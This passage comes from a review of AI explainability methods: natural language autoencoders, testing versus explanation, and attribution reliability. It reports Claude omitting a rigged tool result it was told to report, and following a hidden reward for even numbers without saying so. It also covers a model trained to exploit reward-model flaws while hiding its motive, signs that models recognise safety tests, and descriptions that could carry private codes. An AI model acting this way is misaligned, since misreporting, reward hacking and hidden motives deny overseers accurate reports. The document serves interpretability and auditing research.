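3. The *reconstructor*, a second copy that ends at the same layer, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

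The researchers train both copies to minimise the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, AV is the verbalizer, $z$ is the description it writes and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

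To measure success, they compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The *fraction of variance explained* is

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that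 kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

The two copies could also have developed a private code that people misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, Dingeto found that such pairs did develop private codes in small artificial experiments.

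### Two diagnosed mistakes

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers examined five conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before Claude switched to it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

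Claude seemed to treat the user as someone whose "real" language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language from faint clues. The researchers then found training examples of this kind. This strongly supports the diagnosis because they could check it without relying on the NLA, though only retraining without the faulty examples would show that they were the whole cause.

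In the second case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's output, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. This would have misled a user who needed to know what the tool returned.

The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later drew on this stored answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used an attribution graph to check where the answer came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was still reading the problem, and a competing feature for numbers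 ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence. The graph confirms where the number came from but provides much less evidence about whether Claude intended to deceive.

### Editing a description to test it

An NLA can also turn an edited description back into an activation, so researchers can test cause and effect directly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written anything, the NLA descriptions mentioned a rabbit. Claude's second line normally ended with "rabbit".

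The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated the difference, $\Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$. They then added this difference to Claude's activation at the line break:

$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

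Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a pattern related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even if Claude had not planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a line of code in Claude's instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the description, and changed the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers far more often. The edit did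 not contain the new answer, so it must have affected something earlier in the computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result could also support a weaker reading, in which the added pattern works like an extra instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment shows that the altered state influences the choice, but it doesn't establish whether that state is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

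### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers next tested whether NLAs could help find the cause of harmful behaviour when nobody knew where to look. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had trained on invented documents about a fictional research paper. The paper listed supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit these flaws while hiding the reason. Its habits included putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent, also a Claude model, had to find the single motive behind these habits.

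Anthropic reports that, without seeing any training data, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without them succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed features for particular habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them. NLAs are therefore useful when the relevant training data is rare or unknown, although agents using them still failed at least 85% of the time. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and NLAs did not help. When they could search all of the training data, NLAs raised the success rate.

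Anthropic also uses NLAs to check whether Claude recognises safety tests without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. The NLA descriptions referred to testing on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure fell or stayed the same when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that these results do not establish that Claude believed it was being tested, because an internal state that only registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

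### Why themes are more reliable than details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description falsely stated that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy was 64% for claims about themes, 28% for people and other named things, and 24% for details.

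Dingeto's results suggest why. Probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recovered the overall meaning of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts, after correcting for chance. The activation may not contain the name of a king or the exact wording of a quotation. When Dingeto changed individual specific claims in the descriptions, the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them, although the test is insensitive and probably misses some. A verbalizer that gets the theme right and invents the details therefore loses little reward.

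Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions of several nearby tokens. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so real information should keep appearing, while false details often change from one token to the next. The researchers therefore trust repeated themes more than single details. In the language-switching case, they relied on repeated references to one language across a whole conversation.

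Researchers can check these claims against the original text, but they have no comparable record of the model's reasoning. For example, they could not use a loan application to confirm a claim that the model distrusted the applicant. Anthropic therefore tries to confirm such findings by other methods before relying on them.

### Independent tests

Zhang and Turner tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses by training one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from normal guesses and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were plausible. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Training did quickly remove irrelevant material. When Claude added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed,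 the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models but found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, using only the descriptions, and another checked every claim against the text.

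| Model | Correct answers about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no support in the text. Some of these claims may be true of the model, for instance if they describe its predictions of upcoming text. Lek and colleagues also developed a different training reward, based on the range of activations that could fit a description. This reward kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

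A high reconstruction score does not guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with an argument about changing the meanings of words. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "approved" and "refused" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead readers.

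Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader choose the true account of a conversation over similar false ones. A score of 0% means the reader did no better than with an unrelated description, and 100% means it always chose correctly. A language model reading NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from.

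The loan applicant needs to know what caused the decision, and the results on this are discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes by changing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B misread a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The familiar names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it only once in 30 attempts.

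The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with SAEs or NLAs than with the conversation alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Three of the researchers had worked on the original NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The test let Claude read activations but not alter them, so it is not evidence against experiments that do alter them, such as the Texas and California swap.

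### Cost and later improvements

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, and they can't use the method to monitor all of a model's training. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 36 hours on 16 high-end H100 chips. Probes and SAEs need far less computation once trained, so a company could use them to scan many conversations and reserve NLAs for suspicious ones.

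Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer information from several layers and from earlier tokens. Near the end of training, they rewarded claims that another language model could verify. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training with the ordinary reward helped with some tasks and hurt others. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that reconstructing activations more accurately did not necessarily reproduce a model's behaviour more accurately.

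None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The two researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's experiments suggest instead that the descriptions left out information the activations contained, at least for the two models studied. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

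## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

A bank can find out how often its model is wrong without knowing why. It can run the model on past loans, compare the predictions with whether the borrowers repaid, and repeat this for different groups of customers. Some researchers think such tests should replace explanations of black-box models. They argue that users mainly need to know whether they can rely on an output, and that they can't learn this from an explanation that may not reflect how the model produced it.

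### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument comes mainly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before researchers understood how it relieved pain. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers still only partly understand how it works, but doctors recommend it because clinical tests have shown that it is effective.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should meet the same standard. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper that disputes this conclusion, London observes that decisions in medicine are often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often act on patterns they have observed, without a theory to explain them or reasoning that others can inspect. London therefore puts accuracy first, provided that empirical evidence supports it.

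A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than those who took neither. Explanations are more dependable in structural engineering, where engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand.

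Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) came to a similar conclusion about AI in health care. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they think explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single prediction, because users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. Even a good explanation may not help. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a heatmap may correctly highlight a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist has already seen it and needs to decide whether to order a biopsy.

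The model in the asthma case predicted correctly for pneumonia patients who received the usual care. Supporters of testing can also argue that a clear statement of what it had been tested for could have warned hospitals not to use it to decide who needed treatment. However, the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule, before any trial.

If developers choose a readable model over a more accurate black box, some patients may also get a wrong diagnosis that the black box would have avoided. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, but report that several authors call this preference for readable models a possible "lethal prejudice". The charge applies only where readable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes for many tasks. It does not apply to post-hoc explanations, which leave the model unchanged.

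### The proxy model paradox

Afroogh and colleagues extend the case for testing beyond medicine. Their February 2026 paper has 49 authors, including Alvarez-Melis, who helped develop self-explaining neural networks, and Ghassemi. It lists 13 problems with explainable AI. One of them, the "proxy model paradox", is meant to show that post-hoc explanation cannot succeed even in principle.

Let $M_1$ be a black-box model and $M_2$ a simpler model that someone offers as an explanation of it. The paper defines a set of inadequate explanations:

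$$P=\{M_2 : M_2 \text{ does not completely and faithfully match } M_1\}$$

If $M_2$ is not in $P$, it fully matches $M_1$, so $M_1$ is not a black box and needs no separate explanation. If $M_2$ is in $P$, its relation to $M_1$ is unclear, and a third model has to explain it. The third model either matches completely, which again makes the explanation unnecessary, or needs a fourth model to explain it, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

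The comparison to Russell is too strong, because he derived a contradiction and neither case here contains one. An explanation that matches the model completely has succeeded, even if nobody needs it afterwards. The paper's own definition includes models that are black boxes only temporarily, and a good explanation might make such a model understandable. The endless series isn't necessary either. Ribeiro and colleagues measure how well a LIME surrogate fits by running it and the original model on the same inputs, with no third model. This test doesn't show whether the two compute their outputs in the same way.

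The definition of $P$ also treats an incomplete explanation as unfaithful, although the paper's glossary defines completeness and faithfulness separately. A road map leaves out almost everything about a country and can still show the roads correctly. The statement that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment reveals very little about how the model works, but anyone who can run the model can confirm it. People can therefore know that an explanation is true even when it is much simpler than the model.

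The comparison with a map has limits. A traveller can see that a map is wrong when a road isn't there, but a loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model to check its explanation. A partial account can also mislead by omitting something important, such as the effect of the applicant's postcode. Afroogh and colleagues add that surrogates tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change would reverse the outcome. These are often the cases in which people most want an explanation. Such problems are serious, but they don't follow from logic alone, so researchers have to measure them for each method.

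Afroogh and colleagues accept some partial explanations. They criticize post-hoc explanations that try to win users' trust, but not models that are readable by design. They also want developers to keep using tools such as LIME and SHAP to find faults, which they call "model-centered interpretability". They worry that users will mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. For example, if LIME highlights age in a loan decision, this doesn't show that age affects whether people repay. But a partial explanation still has value if it can lead a developer to a fault.

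### What 34 explanation systems lacked

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a survey by Hoffman and colleagues, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023). Hoffman's team found 165 articles on explainable AI and kept the 33 that described a working system and included explanations it had generated. They rated the 34 systems in these articles by how well the explanations helped users work out how the AI behaves. Each system's rating was the highest level that any part of its explanations reached.

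| Level | What the explanation offers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features the AI looked at | 9 |
| 2 | Examples it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | Rules or reasons behind its decisions | 6 |
| 5 | Reasons for its mistakes | 0 |
| 6 | A way to explore how changes affect the output | 12 |
| 7 | Two-way feedback that improves the system and its explanations | 2 |

(The survey's conclusion counts 11 systems at the top two levels, but the individual scores add up to 14.)

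No system was rated at level 5, although this level matters most to someone harmed by a mistake. One system diagnosed failures in self-driving cars, but it was rated at level 6 because it also let users explore changes. Only 11 of the 165 articles reported experiments with people, which the researchers call a major shortcoming of the field.

The survey is more positive than Afroogh and colleagues suggest when they conclude from it that most explanations are shallow. It reports progress, and the most common rating was level 6. They also conclude that interaction does the most to help people understand a system, but the survey didn't measure whether interaction helps. The survey team put interaction at the top of their scale because of theories about how people learn, and they leave open whether higher-level explanations give users a better understanding. The ratings also involved a good deal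 of judgement, since the first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems before the team refined its definitions.

### What verification would involve

Afroogh and colleagues want expert panels to set testing standards for each field, and certificates to record how a system performed under controlled conditions. People who don't understand the system could then rely on experts they already trust, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists.

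Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and they could likewise certify a model for a particular task and population. Testers would use data from places that did not supply the training data and report results for each subgroup, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a loan model correctly classifies 855 of 900 employees but only 45 of 100 self-employed people. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it does worse than a coin toss for the self-employed.

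Small subgroups are hard to test. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly chosen cases, the highest error rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so } p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors on 3,000 test cases, its error rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 30 of those cases come from a subgroup, its error rate on that subgroup could still be almost 10%.

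Accuracy on stored data also doesn't guarantee that a system will do any good. Afroogh and colleagues mention Kuro, which was 90% accurate but had only 10% user engagement. A trial would compare patient outcomes in clinics that use a model with those in clinics that continue their normal care. Monitoring would have to continue after release because conditions change, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners.

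Monitoring is especially important for AI agents. When several language models work together and choose tools as they go, an explanation of one model's output can miss a failure that arises from their interaction. Afroogh and colleagues recommend complete, tamper-resistant logs, along with software that enforces rules while the agents run.

People can sometimes check each output before they act on it. A programmer can run the code a model has written, and a doctor can order a biopsy to check a model's diagnosis. A bank, however, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. It would have to lend to some of the people its model rejects to measure directly how often those rejections are mistaken.

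Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that verification has drawbacks. Experts may share the biases of their profession or disagree about contested questions, and waiting for their approval can delay useful systems. Powerful interests could also gain control of certification, and people without access to certified experts could be disadvantaged.

### What tests can miss

Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, but explanations can suggest others. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, which gave a reason to try the classifier on web pages, where it did much worse. The bracket-counting circuit likewise led Gao, Rajaram and colleagues to test very long lists. Explanations used this way don't have to be known to be faithful beforehand, because the test can show that they are wrong.

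Cinà and colleagues therefore call the choice between explanation and testing a "false dichotomy". They agree that explanations can't replace trials, but trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat in practice. Explanations could help developers reject a medically implausible model before a trial begins, or show which patient characteristics to balance between the trial groups. Afroogh and colleagues could accept much of this, since they approve of explanations for developers.

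The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. Cinà and colleagues note that an AI system can spread quickly, disadvantage some groups of patients, and become less reliable when its input data change. Medicine also has different rules for some tools than for drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how they can fail.

The two sides disagree more about whether to show explanations to doctors and other users. Cinà and colleagues argue that Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies mainly to images, where a highlighted area doesn't show what the model detected there. When a model uses health records, an explanation can name a patient's glucose level, and a doctor can judge whether that is a sensible reason. But the model may not have relied on that reason, even if it is sensible, and only experiments with users can establish whether such explanations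 help doctors catch errors.

If a certified model is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether it was wrong in their case. If a clerk's typing error caused the rejection, tests on correctly entered data would not reveal it, but an explanation could tell the applicant what to dispute. A loan officer who reviewed the application from the beginning might find the error without an explanation, but the review would not show whether the bank had judged other applicants by the same standard.

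*“Just” accuracy?* argues that decisions about who receives medical resources must be explainable to be fair, however accurate they are. Babic and colleagues, who oppose mandatory explanations, partly agree. Pearson reports in HealthExec that they consider the enthusiasm for explainability in health care "likely overstated". But they may prefer a readable model, even if it is less accurate, where the fairness of the procedure matters.

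## Does tracing to inputs show what the model relied on?

If an input attribution puts most of the weight for a refused loan on a missed payment, nobody can look up whether that is right, because there is no record of the model's true reasons. Suppose a heatmap for the label "bird" highlights the sky. The network may have relied on the sky, or it may have relied on the bird and the heatmap is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that people can't tell which by looking. A sensible heatmap can also be wrong, since a faulty method might highlight the bird when the network relied on the sky.

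Researchers get around this by randomizing the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, training a model to rely on something they chose, or proving mathematically what a method cannot do.

### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of objects. The researchers randomised its layers one after another, starting from the output, and computed new heatmaps for the same photographs at each step.

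Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation to get finer detail, also failed.

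With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for much longer. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Someone who looked at the size of the scores but not their sign might not notice that the network no longer worked.

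In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, finding that the earlier paper's results depend on the task and the data. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those it produced for a random network. The objection is fair, because when a picture contains a single object, a good heatmap and a bad one may both cover it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*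 (2021) found that the methods that leave the gradients unmodified all give different explanations when the weights are scrambled. Passing a sanity check shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way, so the explanation could still highlight the wrong inputs.

### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test requires a model whose reasons the researchers know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a misleading signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They then added the signal to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal only if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the class that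 had carried it in training. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

In pictures that contained the tag, the attributions did highlight it. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, the four methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81, but the heatmaps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its full title, that explanations are driven by an input's salience rather than by how informative it is for the task. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

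A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. The researchers compared heatmaps of such pictures from networks with and without the shortcut. The heatmaps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. However, a user normally has no clean network for comparison, and the differences don't indicate that a tag is involved. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

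The 2022 study also tested whether people could find the shortcuts. About 200 participants, half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

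| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture | 3 | 3 |
| The training pictures that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. People rejected the faulty classifier only when they had been warned and saw scores for named concepts. This helps explain why LIME did so well with the wolves and huskies, where the false cue was obvious and there was no correct classifier whose explanations might also have highlighted it. If developers suspect a particular shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise them to take pictures that contain it and compute attributions for the class associated with it.

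### When methods disagree

An analyst who doesn't know of a shortcut to test for might run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy weighed towards refusal in one method's results and against it in another's.

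The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They measured, for example, the share of top inputs that two methods had in common and the share that both put in the same position. If two top-five lists have three inputs in common but only one in the same position, the shares are 60% and 20%.

The methods often disagreed even when the model had only seven inputs. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

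In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. When SHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient times input. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their everyday work, 12 described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving them. The sample is small, but none of the favoured rules of thumb involves testing an explanation against the model.

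Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may measure different things. In the loan example, LIME's score for the missed payment was −27.5 or −35 depending on how much weight it gave to distant applications, and both figures correctly described the model. An analyst who sees only two rankings can't tell whether they differ for this reason or because one is wrong.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers choosing how much. This would make the explanations less confusing for analysts, but the methods could agree and still be wrong about what the model relied on.

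*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that the inputs credited for a decision often differ between equally accurate models of different types, even after allowing for random variation in training. A bank that reports one model's SHAP values has usually not checked whether another equally accurate model would have produced a different reason for the applicant's result.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose income and spending carry nearly the same information. Of two equally good models, one may rely more on income and the other more on spending. If the bank retrains and gets the second model instead of the first, a faithful ranking of the inputs has to change. A ranking could stay the same only by being wrong about one of the models or leaving the two inputs unordered. The core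 proof takes four lines and was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### Why an attribution can't predict the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for this purpose.

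Two models can give an input the same attribution but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose income is the only input, and an applicant who earns £30,000 has a 20% chance of approval, while a typical applicant earns £40,000 and has a 70% chance. Contributions must add up to the difference between the two chances, so income gets −50 points. Between those incomes, the chance might rise steadily in one model, but fall to 15% at £31,000 and then climb to 70% in another. An extra £1,000 would raise the applicant's chance under the first model and lower it under the second, although the attribution is −50 points in both.

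The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers any method that has this adding-up property (completeness) and is also *linear*. Here, linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about.
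- The models under consideration must be flexible enough to behave in one way within that range and bend freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but purely linear models can't.

Now take any rule for deciding from the attribution whether more income helps or hurts. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it correctly answers "hurts", and its specificity the chance that it correctly answers "helps", each for the model on which it does worst. Then

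$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can beat that trade-off.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction in which an input should change, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The image result matters less because the tests concerned single pixels, and people who use heatmaps usually care about regions.

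The −50 is still a correct comparison of the applicant with a typical one, despite the theorem, but it is a mistake to treat it as a forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. For example, the bank can add £5,000 to the applicant's income and run the model again to see whether that reverses the refusal.

Questions about a whole range of values take more queries. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an output ever changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as one input moves by up to $\delta$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. Trying $n$ random values never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

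$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the input and $L=1$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels of a watermark would need about 20,000.

### When Shapley values rank inputs wrongly

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on different grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of input values that fixes the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. They show that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, and can even give the relevant one a value of zero.

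Suppose a bank grades a loan's risk from 0 (lowest) to 4 (highest) based on whether the government guarantees the loan and whether the applicant has a job.

| Guarantee | Job | Risk grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

An applicant with a guarantee and a job gets grade 1. The guarantee alone determines this grade, so the job is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. If all four combinations are equally common, the average grade is 1.5. Learning about the guarantee first lowers the expected grade from 1.5 to 1, but learning about it after the job raises it from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel out, so the guarantee's Shapley value is 0. Learning about the job first lowers the expected grade by 1, but learning about it after the guarantee changes nothing, so the job's Shapley value is −0.5. Anyone who read only these two values would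 conclude that the job decided the grade.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves the misranking for a general family of functions. More computing power doesn't help, because even the exact values have this problem. A defender could reply that −0.5 correctly answers a different question, which is how the applicant's facts moved the grade away from the average. The examples also don't show how often trained models produce such rankings. But an applicant who asks what determined the grade wants to know about the guarantee, which the Shapley values leave out.

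### Suppressor variables

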